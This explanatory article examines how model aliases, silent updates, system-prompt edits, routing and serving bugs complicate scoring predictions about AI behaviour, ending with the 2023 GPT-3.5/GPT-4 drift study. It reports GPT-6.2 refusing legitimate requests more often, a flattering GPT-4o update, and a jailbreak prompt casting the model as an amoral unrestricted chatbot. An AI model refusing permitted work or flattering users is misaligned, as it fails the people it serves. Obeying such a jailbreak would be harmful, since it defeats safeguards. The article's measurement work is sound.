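# Model version changes and silent updates as obstacles to scoring predictions of AI behaviour

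## What is "the model" that a prediction about AI behaviour refers to?

A prediction about AI behaviour is a statement of what an AI system will do in some situation, such as "ChatGPT will refuse to explain how to pick a lock." Safety researchers and forecasters make such predictions about language models, the programs behind chatbots. To score a prediction like this one, someone gives the system the request and marks the prediction right or wrong based on the answer.

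The lock-picking sentence is not yet ready to mark, because ChatGPT is an OpenAI product and more than one model can answer under that name on the same day. Schock (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 in ChatGPT* that in late November 2026 OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 to users on the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans, but not to those on Free and Go. According to Schock's summary of the system card (the safety report that OpenAI publishes alongside a model), GPT-6.2 also refuses legitimate requests slightly more often. Two people, one on Free and one on Plus, could therefore ask the same question about locks on the same afternoon, and only one of them might get an explanation. The same day, Blake (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* that OpenAI was about to withdraw an older model from ChatGPT, so a prediction with a long enough deadline would still be open after one of the models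 it might refer to was gone.

### Weights, snapshots and aliases

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pre-training, a computer adjusts billions of numbers in the network, called weights, until it is good at predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. In post-training, which includes fine-tuning, developers adjust the weights further with example conversations and feedback, so that the model holds a dialogue, follows instructions and declines certain requests. Chatting with the model does not change the weights, which stay the same until the developer trains again and replaces them with a new set.

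A snapshot is one fixed version of a model, which the provider usually offers under a dated or numbered identifier. An alias is a name that points to whichever snapshot the provider currently chooses. Anthropic has used both for its Claude models. Its *Model IDs and versioning* gives claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 as an example of a snapshot and claude-sonnet-4-5 as an alias that resolves to the most recent dated snapshot of that version. If Anthropic issued another dated snapshot, a prediction about the alias would then refer to a different model, while a prediction about the dated identifier would still refer to the same one.

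A model's name doesn't reliably show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. Anthropic dropped dates from its model names starting with the 4.6 generation, so claude-sonnet-4-6 looks like an alias but is a snapshot. Anthropic says it is a common misconception that such names are aliases. Some aliases are broader than others. OpenAI's developer catalogue, *Models*, lists Chat Latest, which refers to the newest "Instant" model in ChatGPT, and Daybreak Blue, an alias for a class of general-purpose models with safeguards for defensive security work. A prediction about Daybreak Blue therefore refers to an access arrangement more than to a particular model.

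Most everyday predictions, and much official documentation, refer to models by a family name such as "GPT-5". *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), a study of what providers disclose about changes to their models, treats "GPT-5" as the name of a product line and gpt-5-2025-08-07 as the name of one immutable version.

### What surrounds the weights

Even if a forecaster specifies the exact model snapshot, the answer a user sees depends on several things besides the weights.

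The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a provider places before the user's text. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the Claude apps put one at the start of every conversation to supply current information and encourage certain behaviour, such as discussing topics factually. Anthropic revises it from time to time. The company publishes one version of the core prompt for its current models, which applies to some chats with web search off. Chats with search on use other, unpublished versions, so turning on web search can change the model's instructions as well as its tools.

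A model's behaviour also depends on its settings. Reasoning models work through a problem in text before they answer, and the provider sets how long they do this by default. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI periodically adjusts this "thinking time" and tunes it separately for each model.

A router is software that decides which model receives a request. OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 describes a router that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the tools it needed and any explicit request from the user, such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on signals like users' manual switches between models. Once a user reached a usage limit, smaller versions of both models took over. Routing complicates predictions about refusals, because OpenAI also rerouted some sensitive conversations.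 By October 2025, it was sending conversations that showed signs of acute distress to a different model from the one that would otherwise have answered.

The arrangement has since become simpler for some customers. In August 2026, OpenAI moved free users to GPT-5.6 Luna and gave Plus and Pro subscribers a retuned GPT-5.6 Sol (*Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, 2026). The Japanese edition of the post adds that, for those subscribers, a single model now produces both instant and reasoned answers. This removes one source of doubt for predictions about paying users, but the model still differs between plans.

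Filters, or safety classifiers, are separate programs that inspect the request or the answer and can block either. A user whose request is refused often cannot tell whether the model declined it or a filter blocked it. The same model can also sit behind different filters at different companies. Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's Azure service applies content filtering by default to OpenAI's GPT-5 models, while OpenAI's own service for developers does not. The last component is the serving software, which runs the weights on chips and may store them at reduced numerical precision to save memory and time. Of the hosting companies in Abraham and Bucknall's sample, only Together AI disclosed the precision for each model.

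Most of these parts differ between a chat product and an API (application programming interface), which lets a developer's own program send text to a model and get the answer back. Developers who use an API write their own system prompt and pick a model by its identifier, while the provider makes those choices in the chat product. The two can even carry different models under one name. Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026) reported that the Sol that OpenAI retuned in August was available only in ChatGPT's Chat experience, so "GPT-5.6 Sol" referred to one version there and another elsewhere. After OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 and left its API unchanged, a judge could still test a prediction about GPT-4o, but only through the API. In Abraham and Bucknall's sample, seven providers ran both a chatbot and an API, and none disclosed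 which dated snapshot the chatbot was using, which makes it hard to make a precise prediction about a chat product.

The served configuration is everything that shapes an answer at a given moment: weights, system prompt, settings, tools, filters, routing and serving software. A prediction about "the model" is nearly always a prediction about a served configuration that the forecaster has not specified.

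### Why the same prompt can get two answers

If a judge asks the question twice and gets an explanation one time and a refusal the other, a configuration change is only one of three possible causes.

The most common source of variation is random sampling. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. For a token with score z, the probability is exp(z/T) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens, where T is a setting called temperature. If the only candidate openings are "Sorry", with a score of 2, and "Sure", with a score of 1, the model opens with "Sorry" about 73 per cent of the time at T = 1 and about 88 per cent at T = 0.5. At a temperature of zero, by convention, the software always picks the token with the highest score.

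Users often get different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature zero, because of small numerical variation in serving. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of an addition can matter: in standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The same calculation would still give the same result each time, but a server handles many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), which takes this account from Horace He and the company Thinking Machines Lab, attributes much of the variation that users see to batching, since the same request is grouped with different requests on different runs. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer continues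 from that token.

Identical requests to a model often produce different outputs. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that, at temperature zero, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini gave different outputs roughly a quarter of the time, compared with less than a tenth for llama3.1-8b, a small model whose weights Meta has made public. These figures count any difference in the text, including between two refusals worded differently, so behaviour should change less often. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that even the probabilities GPT-4.1 returned for the one-letter prompt "x" varied between identical requests over two weeks.

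The remaining cause is a real change of configuration. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that providers may put a new version behind an old name without announcing it, and OpenAI warns developers that identical requests can give slightly different outputs over time. OpenAI's API offers a seed, which fixes the random draws, and a system_fingerprint field, which helps developers track changes on OpenAI's side, but neither ensures that a name always refers to the same model. Abraham and Bucknall note that a seed or a temperature of zero reduces variation within one snapshot but does not keep that snapshot in service.

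Sampling and batching cause random variation around a stable refusal rate, whereas a real change shifts the rate itself. One answer isn't enough to tell these apart, so a sensible prediction is about how often a configuration refuses over many attempts. "ChatGPT will refuse" is incomplete even if the exact configuration is known, because it doesn't give a rate.

### Capability and behaviour

Some predictions are about a model's capability, meaning what it can do when prompted well. Others are about its behaviour, meaning what it does by default when an ordinary user asks. The lock-picking prediction is about behaviour. A large model's training data almost certainly covered how pin tumbler locks work, so the open question is whether the model will explain it when asked.

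A model's behaviour changes more easily than its capabilities. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a 2023 essay, argues that capabilities come from pre-training, which developers do not repeat because it takes months for the largest models, whereas behaviour depends heavily on fine-tuning, which is cheap and which developers do regularly. Fine-tuning can bring out or suppress a capability. The essay replied to readers who took a study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that year, by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable, although the measurements were equally consistent with a change in behaviour. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o also changed the model's behaviour, making it so flattering that the company withdrew the update within days.

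The distinction between capability and behaviour is less clear than it sounds. The essay acknowledges that users whose prompts have stopped working get little comfort from hearing that the model still has the ability. Capability under a product name can also shift without new pre-training. For example, a provider that shortens a reasoning model's thinking time will probably get worse answers to hard problems from the same weights. Abraham and Bucknall propose that a large enough capability shift after release should oblige a provider to evaluate the model again. Still, a forecaster should expect refusals, tone and length to change before capability does.

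### What a score requires

To score a prediction, a judge needs a claim, a probability, a test, a date and a resolution rule, written beforehand, that decides whether the prediction is true, false or void. The lock-picking sentence has only the claim. A fuller version might give a probability of 0.8 that on 1 March a certain snapshot, reached through the API with no system prompt, will refuse at least 80 of 100 listed requests for lock-picking instructions. The test consists of the list of requests and a way of deciding what counts as a refusal, which is hard when a model explains the mechanism but withholds the technique. The resolution rule covers, among other things, what happens if the snapshot is no longer available by March.

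A common way to turn this into a number is the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome,

(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. With p = 0.8, the forecaster scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the claim comes true and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Somebody who answers 0.5 to everything gets 0.25 every time.

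Suppose the forecast does not specify the configuration, and the snapshot refuses 84 of the 100 requests through the API but 71 through the chat app, which has its own system prompt. The same forecast then scores 0.04 if the judge uses the API and 0.64 if the judge uses the app. The difference has nothing to do with the forecaster's knowledge of AI, and averaging over many predictions will not remove it if judges tend to use the app.

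This ambiguity exists even if nobody changes anything, and silent updates add to it over time. Abraham and Bucknall define a silent update as a change to a deployed system that "materially affects user-facing behavior without corresponding public disclosure". An undisclosed change to a filter or a routing policy counts, even if the weights stay the same. To grade providers, they use a stricter definition, which treats a change as silent unless a disclosure ties it to a specific named version and an effective date.

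The two wordings can classify the same update differently. On 16 March 2026 OpenAI announced an update to GPT-5.3 Instant that improved the tone of its follow-ups and cut down on teaser phrases. The update was not silent in the general sense, because OpenAI published a dated notice. But the model kept the name GPT-5.3 Instant, so on a strict reading of the tighter wording the notice names no version that a judge could tell apart from the previous one. For scoring, the strict reading is the useful one. It defines a silent update as a change to a served configuration that affects behaviour and that the provider does not disclose with a version and a date. OpenAI came closer to meeting that standard of disclosure in October 2026, when it published a separate safety card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), for updated models that kept their old names. The card is labelled "October 2026 update",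 so a forecaster at least has a label to record.

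## In what ways can a deployed model change while its name stays the same?

New weights, such as those behind GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, are one of several things that can change while a model's name stays the same. A provider can also edit the system prompt, send some requests to a different model, alter the software that runs the weights, or adjust a filter or default setting. For anyone scoring a prediction, it matters whether the provider told users about the change and whether a more exact name would have shown it.

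### An alias moves to new weights

A program that calls a model through an API sends the model's name with each request. The provider's server looks up the name and passes the request to the matching snapshot. If the name is an alias, the provider can match it to a different snapshot, and the next request goes to different weights without any change to the developer's program.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, repeatedly changed the model behind the name deepseek-chat. Abraham and Bucknall counted ten documented releases in nineteen months. DeepSeek's *Change Log* gives a date and a version for each, from V2-0517 on 17 May 2024 to V3.2 on 1 December 2025. The releases were unevenly spaced. Two came in December 2024, on the 10th and the 26th, so a forecast made on 5 December with a one-month deadline would have spanned three models.

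When V3-0324 replaced V3 under the name deepseek-chat on 24 March 2025, DeepSeek reported that the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school pupils, rose from 39.6 to 59.4 per cent. On those figures, a prediction that deepseek-chat would get fewer than half of the AIME questions right became false that day. The same update brought the model's writing style closer to that of R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model.

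DeepSeek published a version and a date for each of these updates, so they were not silent. For V3.1, in August 2025, it also emailed developers (DeepSeek's *Important Update* (2025)). A judge who knows the day of a test can therefore work out which model answered. But if a forecaster wrote only "deepseek-chat", the judge can't tell from the log which of the ten models the forecaster had in mind.

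The model behind a name can also change when the name includes a version number. DeepSeek released deepseek-v4-flash on 24 April 2026. On 31 July it put a new model behind that name, with the same architecture and size but new post-training. Its app and website stayed on the old model, so for a while they differed from the API. On 10 September DeepSeek retired V4 Flash and sent requests for the name to V4.1 Flash, the third model behind the name in less than five months. The July update also casts some doubt on the idea that post-training mostly affects behaviour rather than capability, since DeepSeek reported that the retrained model far exceeded the preview of the larger V4-Pro on benchmarks.

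Other providers document the practice. Anthropic told developers in 2025 that it typically moved its aliases to a new snapshot within a week of release, and advised them to use dated identifiers in finished products. Google moved gemini-flash-latest to gemini-3-flash-preview on 21 January 2026 and to gemini-3.5-flash on 19 May. A table in Google's cloud documentation lists each automatically updated alias beside the stable version it currently points to. The stable version of Gemini 2.0 Flash had its own numbered name, gemini-2.0-flash-001, but for Gemini 2.5 Pro both columns list gemini-2.5-pro, so the table has no more specific name for developers to choose.

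### Google redirects a dated name

In the spring of 2025, developers who wanted a fixed version of Gemini 2.5 Pro could use gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25, which Google released on 4 April. On 6 May, Google released gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06 and redirected the older name to it. Developers reported the redirect, and Google documents it in its release notes.

Google mentioned the redirect in one sentence near the end of its announcement, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* (Kilpatrick, 2025), and said developers did not need to take any action. The notice was easy to miss. The programmer Simon Willison rushed out a new release of his Gemini plug-in to support the 05-06 name, then found that the release was unnecessary (Willison, 2025).

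The redirect was also visible in the replies from Google's API, which include a field called modelVersion. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, a developer who had requested 03-25 posted an API reply in which that field read 05-06. The developer had expected a wrong name to produce an error and had spent hours looking for a fault in the code. This was not a silent update by the definition used here, since Google gave a version and a date. But a forecaster who had named the dated model would have had to read an announcement to the end, or check a field that few people look at, to learn that the name now pointed to a different model.

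On 26 June Google redirected both preview names to gemini-2.5-pro, the finished version. The name containing 03-25 had referred to the original model for 32 days and to its successor for 51, and it now referred to a third model. One user noticed a change in style and level of detail and asked on the forum whether Google had quietly swapped the model. A reply in *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?* confirmed the redirect, which Google had scheduled in its release notes three weeks earlier. The user also thought the new answers were worse, but that is one person's impression.

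Google has also redirected the names of stable models, whose users arguably have less reason to expect it than users of previews. Its model guide says that stable models "usually don't change" and gives gemini-3.5-flash as an example (Google). On 8 October 2026 Google deprecated gemini-3.5-flash and began sending requests for it to gemini-3.6-flash. It did the same that day to gemini-3.7-flash, which it had released eight weeks earlier.

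Redirects keep products built on these models working, but for scoring they are worse than a shutdown. A judge who tried to test a prediction about gemini-2.0-flash after Google shut it down in June 2026 would have found the model gone. A judge who requests gemini-3.5-flash today gets an answer from a different model and may score the prediction without noticing. Anthropic, by contrast, commits to never updating the weights behind a model identifier. It releases any new version under a new identifier and gives each identifier its own retirement date.

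### Someone edits the system prompt

An edit to the system prompt takes effect as soon as the provider saves it. It requires no training, and one employee can make it in minutes.

Three public examples from 2025 involve Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* reports that a modified system prompt reached users of the social network X each time, and that the company blamed two of the cases on rogue employees and one on a bad update. In February, the chatbot briefly left out sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

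The May incident is the best documented. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, somebody changed the prompt of the Grok bot on X, according to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025). Grok then began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI said the edit "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and broke its internal policies. Whoever made the edit had bypassed the company's review process. The statement came on 16 May, after users had already noticed. A forecaster who predicted on 13 May that Grok would almost never raise South African politics without being asked would have been wrong a day later, although xAI attributed the whole episode to the prompt.

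Afterwards xAI promised to check prompt changes more strictly, have a team watch Grok's answers around the clock, and publish the prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. In July Grok posted racist and antisemitic replies, and xAI withdrew prompt changes, as The Decoder (2025) reported. The company blamed an update to code upstream of the bot, saying that the code was separate from the language model and that the update had been live for 16 hours.

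In May 2025, xAI and Anthropic were among the few major companies with public system prompts, according to TechYes' *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*. A published prompt helps a judge reconstruct the model's instructions on a given day. But it is the provider's account of what it runs, and an employee who bypasses review to edit the live prompt could easily leave the public copy unchanged.

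Prompt edits that only concern style can also affect how well a model works. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a postmortem from April 2026, covers three changes to Claude Code, the company's programming agent. One was a line added to the system prompt on 16 April that told the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic had tested the prompt internally for several weeks and found no loss of quality. After users complained, it ran a broader set of evaluations with individual lines removed, and one of them showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 with the new line in place. Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April and explained the change publicly a few days later.

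### A router sends the request to another model

OpenAI announced its GPT-5 router at launch. The rerouting of sensitive conversations in ChatGPT was more contentious because it also affected people who had picked a particular model. Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, said in September 2025 that the switch was temporary and happened message by message, and that users could ask ChatGPT which model was active. Users who knew about the policy still had to ask to find out whether it had applied to them.

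Outsiders have even less information about routing when they use an API. Abraham and Bucknall did not try to measure it, because no provider in their sample discloses in its API responses which route a request took. The problem is worst for predictions about safety. If a router sends distressed or risky messages to a different model, a test made up of such messages will mostly measure that model, while a test about cooking recipes will still measure the one the forecaster named.

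A provider can also send requests to the wrong servers by accident. In August 2025 Anthropic began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a longer context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. The error started small on 5 August and grew after a routine change to load balancing on the 29th. At the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Learn Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), an unofficial copy of Anthropic's postmortem, reports that about 30 per cent of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message, while misrouting peaked at 0.18 per cent of requests on Amazon's Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004 per cent on Google's Vertex AI. A judge testing Sonnet 4 through Vertex AI would almost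 certainly have missed the error.

An error of this size is enough to flip a prediction. Suppose that correctly configured servers refuse 84 of 100 lock-picking requests and the wrong ones refuse 50. (These are invented numbers; Anthropic reported poorer answers, not changed refusals.) With 16 per cent of requests misrouted, the expected number of refusals is

0.84 × 84 + 0.16 × 50 ≈ 79

and a forecast of at least 80 is now more likely to fail than to come true. Anthropic's routing was also "sticky", meaning that a user whose request reached the wrong server tended to stay there for follow-up messages. A judge who asked all the questions in one conversation could therefore have seen a rate near 84 or one near 50.

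Users noticed the drop in quality before Anthropic explained it. The company's status page, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that Anthropic had identified the root causes by 12 September, more than five weeks after the misrouting began, and published the postmortem on the 17th. Anthropic said that bugs alone were responsible and that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load.

### The serving software changes

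Two of the three bugs in that postmortem did not involve routing. One of them began on 25 August, when Anthropic misconfigured some of its servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The error occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that did not belong in the answer, so users who wrote in English might see Thai or Chinese characters in the reply. Anthropic rolled the change back on 2 September.

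The other bug affected how the software picks a token. To save computation, software often keeps only the highest-scoring candidates and draws from those. Code that Anthropic deployed in late August exposed a fault in the compiler, the program that translates code for the chip. The fault sometimes made the software drop the most probable token. In the earlier example of a model choosing between "Sorry" and "Sure", dropping "Sorry" makes the model open with "Sure" every time, even though its weights are unchanged. Anthropic first found the fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 and reported on 12 September that it had affected Opus 3 too.

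Anthropic guarantees in its documentation that the weights behind a model identifier stay the same, but notes that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change. If a previously stable model starts to behave differently, Anthropic says, an infrastructure update is the most likely cause.

A model's answers can vary without any update. Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab sent the same question to the open-weight model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. After they rewrote the software so that batch size no longer affected the arithmetic, all 1,000 answers were identical. They counted differences in wording, though, so the result is no evidence that refusal rates change with traffic.

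A change in numerical precision lasts longer. Developers commonly store weights as 16-bit numbers, and a host can round them to 8 or 4 bits. Four bits can represent at most 16 values, so a weight of 0.237 might become 0.25. Each rounding error is tiny, but billions of them together can shift the scores of the candidate tokens. Some formats reduce the error by giving each small group of weights its own scale. Abraham and Bucknall found that Together AI discloses that it serves OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format called MXFP4, while Groq serves the same weights without disclosing the precision. The two versions may well behave almost identically, but customers can't confirm this from the documentation.

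Faults in the software around a model can also change its behaviour. On 26 March 2026 Anthropic changed Claude Code to clear the model's older reasoning from any session that had been idle for more than an hour. Because of a bug, it kept clearing the reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Code reviews and automated tests missed the bug, and Anthropic took more than a week to confirm the cause before fixing it on 10 April. The bug affected only resumed sessions, so a judge who opened a new session for every test question would have recorded normal behaviour.

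### Defaults, filters and hosts

On 4 March 2026 Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because at high effort Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's own tests, medium effort was slightly less capable and much faster. A dialog inside the program explained the change, and users could switch back with a command, but most stayed on medium. After complaints, Anthropic restored the higher default on 7 April.

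Counting the session bug and the prompt edit, Opus 4.6 in Claude Code changed six times in 47 days under one model name, on 4 March, 26 March, 7 April, 10 April, 16 April and 20 April. The changes overlapped and affected different users, and at first neither Anthropic's staff nor its evaluations could reproduce the complaints. Anthropic says the API was not affected, so a prediction tested there would have been much less exposed to these changes than one tested in Claude Code.

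Developers using an API can usually protect themselves by setting such values explicitly, but providers can remove the option. In July 2026 Google deprecated temperature and two related sampling settings in its Gemini API. A forecaster who specified "temperature zero" before then relied on a setting that Google has since started to phase out.

Safety filters can also change while a model's name stays the same. Google released a "civic integrity" filter for the Gemini API on 24 September 2024 and announced it in the same release notes as its new models. Since November 2026, DeepSeek has let developers switch on a safety check that reviews requests and answers and returns a refusal marker when it finds a risk. Two services built on the same DeepSeek model can therefore refuse different things if only one has the check switched on.

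Cloud hosts, which offer other companies' models under the same or very similar names, pose the same difficulty. Azure's default filters, mentioned earlier, are one example. Retirement dates also differ. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon Bedrock listed it until 10 September. Cohere retired its command-r-03-2024 model in September 2025, but Bedrock kept serving it until August 2026. A judge may therefore still be able to test a prediction about a retired model on another host, though perhaps with different filters or precision. Groq, however, automatically moves requests for some older Llama models to newer ones.

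The table assumes that the forecaster has named one snapshot by its dated or numbered identifier and that the judge requests that identifier.

| What happens | What changes | Would a dated identifier reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| The provider moves an alias | The weights behind the alias | Yes. The dated snapshot and the alias now lead to different models |
| The provider redirects a dated or numbered name | The weights | Not by itself. Google's replies showed the new version in a separate field |
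| Someone edits the system prompt | The model's standing instructions | No |
| A router sends the request elsewhere | The model or server that answers some requests | No. Abraham and Bucknall found no provider that shows the route in its API responses |
| The provider changes the serving software or precision | The arithmetic and the choice of tokens | No |
| The provider changes default reasoning effort | How long the model reasons | No, but a judge who sets the effort explicitly avoids the problem |
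| The provider adds or changes a filter | Which requests and answers get through | No |
| A different host serves the model | Filters, precision and retirement date | No. Two hosts can use the same name |

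## How much did GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 change between March and June 2023?

If a new snapshot answers almost every question as the old one did, confusing the two will rarely hurt a forecaster. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known attempt to measure the difference, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT. On some tasks, the two versions of GPT-4 behaved very differently. Drafts of the study report very different numbers for the same headline result, so it matters which draft a reader has seen.

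### What the researchers compared

OpenAI offered March and June 2023 snapshots of each model through its API. Chen and colleagues sent the same prompts to all four, using the default system prompt and a low temperature of 0.1. They did not test the ChatGPT app.

The first draft, from July 2023, covered four tasks. A revision dated 1 August covers eight:

- 1,000 questions asking whether a number is prime or composite
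- 500 questions asking how many "happy" numbers lie in a short interval (a number is happy if adding up the squares of its digits, again and again, ends at 1, as with 13: 1 + 9 = 10, then 1 + 0 = 1)
- 100 sensitive questions that a model is not supposed to answer directly
- 1,506 multiple-choice questions from public opinion polls
- questions that require facts from several Wikipedia passages, which the model looks up through a software framework called LangChain
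- 50 recent programming problems from the "easy" category of the website LeetCode
- questions from the US medical licensing exam
- 467 visual puzzles, written out as grids of numbers

Each task has its own main measure, such as accuracy, the share of questions answered directly, or the share of programs that pass LeetCode's tests. Chen and colleagues also recorded the length of each reply and the answer mismatch, or how often the two versions gave different final answers to the same prompt. Mismatch captures changes that cancel out in an average. On the medical exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell by about four points, but 12.2 per cent of its answers changed, because the June version corrected some old mistakes and made new ones. GPT-3.5's accuracy moved by less than one point, while 27.9 per cent of its answers changed. A prediction of GPT-3.5's exam score would therefore have held up much better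 than a prediction of its answer to any particular question.

The table gives the main results from the revision, in per cent.

| Task and measure | GPT-4, March to June | GPT-3.5, March to June |
|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite, correct | 84.0 to 51.1 | 49.6 to 76.2 |
| Happy numbers, correct | 83.6 to 35.2 | 30.6 to 48.2 |
| Sensitive questions, answered | 21 to 5 | 2 to 8 |
| Opinion questions, answered | 97.6 to 22.1 | up 2 points |
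| Wikipedia questions, exact match | 1.2 to 37.8 | down almost 9 points |
| Code, accepted as written | 52 to 10 | 22 to 2 |
| Code, accepted without the added text | 52 to 70 | 46 to 48 |
| Medical exam, correct | 86.6 to 82.4 | down 0.8 points |
| Visual puzzles, exact match | up 2 points | up 2 points |

### What moved

GPT-4 got much worse at both arithmetic tasks, and most of the fall seems to have come from the June version skipping the step-by-step reasoning that the prompts asked for. Such reasoning usually helps on problems that take several steps. The March version wrote an average of 638 characters for each prime-number question, while the June version wrote about four, enough for a bare "[No]". On happy numbers the average fell from 2,164 characters to 10. When Chen and colleagues asked the same questions without the step-by-step instruction, the two versions' accuracy was much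 closer. On primes, the March version scored 59.6 per cent and the June version 51.0 per cent, and on happy numbers they scored 27.0 and 32.0 per cent.

GPT-4 also refused to answer more often in June. When it refused a sensitive question in March, it usually explained why at some length, but in June it simply apologised. When given a popular jailbreak prompt that tells the model to play an amoral chatbot with no restrictions, the March version answered 78 per cent of the same sensitive questions and the June version answered 31 per cent. The biggest shift was on the opinion polls, where the June version often replied that, as an AI, it had no personal opinions.

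The code result turned on formatting. The prompts asked for code only, and the researchers pasted each reply unedited into LeetCode's automatic judge. The June version wrapped its code in rows of backquotes, which make a chat window display text as code and make the file invalid as a program. LeetCode accepted 26 of the March version's 50 programs and only 5 of the June version's. After the researchers removed the extra text, it accepted 35 of the June programs and still 26 of the March ones. The same replies therefore show a fall of 42 points or a rise of 18, depending on whether the judge strips out a formatting mark. (The rise amounts to nine problems, so chance could account for some of it.)

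Formatting had the opposite effect on the Wikipedia questions. In one example, the March version found the right answer but laid out its reply in a way that LangChain could not read, which caused an error. Much of the June version's jump to 37.8 per cent may therefore be due to layout. In a separate test of simple instructions, the model had to answer yes or no inside square brackets. GPT-4 complied 99.5 per cent of the time in March and 0.5 per cent in June, when it used the brackets but capitalised the first letter.

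Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions in general, and that this explains many of the other changes. That fits the arithmetic and code results. It is less convincing as a general explanation, because GPT-4's accuracy on individual text-formatting instructions, such as adding a comma to each word, rose or fell by no more than four points between March and June. It did get worse at combining two of these instructions.

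GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction to GPT-4 on five of the eight tasks. It improved at both kinds of arithmetic and answered slightly more of the sensitive and opinion questions, but did worse on the Wikipedia questions. Someone who used GPT-4's changes to predict the direction of GPT-3.5's would have been wrong on most of the tasks.

### How much of this was chance

Even at a temperature of 0.1, two runs of the same snapshot sometimes give different answers. Chen and colleagues measured how often this happened with GPT-3.5 on the opinion polls. When they ran each version twice, the answers differed on 2.8 per cent of questions for the March version and 7.0 per cent for the June version. Between the March and June versions, 27 per cent of the answers changed. That is nearly four times the larger repeat figure, so GPT-3.5's opinions changed between snapshots by more than run-to-run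 variation would explain.

This control is the best feature of the design, but it covers only one model and one task. The researchers report no repeat runs for the medical exam, for example, so it is hard to say how much of GPT-4's 12.2 per cent mismatch on it is noise. The largest shifts, such as a 75-point drop in response rate over 1,506 questions, are too big to be sampling accidents and don't need a control, but smaller ones do. Later work has been no more careful on this point. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews several studies of behavioural drift, including this one, and finds that none of them states the smallest change it could have detected.

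### The objection about prime numbers

Most people first heard of the study through the much more dramatic figures in the abstract of its July draft, which Futurism's *Model Behavior* quoted. The abstract put GPT-4's accuracy at identifying primes at 97.6 per cent in March and 2.4 per cent in June, while GPT-3.5's appeared to rise from 7.4 to 86.8 per cent. Many users already suspected that OpenAI was making GPT-4 worse, perhaps to save money, and the draft went viral. Some of the coverage also misdescribed the test. Fortune (2023) reported that the researchers had repeatedly asked the model about one number, 17077, when they had used 500 different numbers.

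All 500 of those numbers were prime, as the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, discussed earlier. On such a test, a model that always answers yes scores 100 per cent and a model that always answers no scores zero, even though neither has checked any of the numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore also tested 500 composite numbers in the same range, each the product of two primes. They left out any with a factor below 30 so that a model could not take a shortcut such as looking at the last digit.

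The March version of GPT-4 called nearly all of these composite numbers prime too. The June version called nearly everything composite, while GPT-3.5 had switched the other way. Narayanan and Kapoor interpreted this as a change in the default guess, with all four snapshots about equally bad at the task and mostly guessing. Kapoor later speculated in the Scientific American article *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that OpenAI's fine-tuning data after March might have contained fewer primes and more composites, which nobody outside OpenAI can check.

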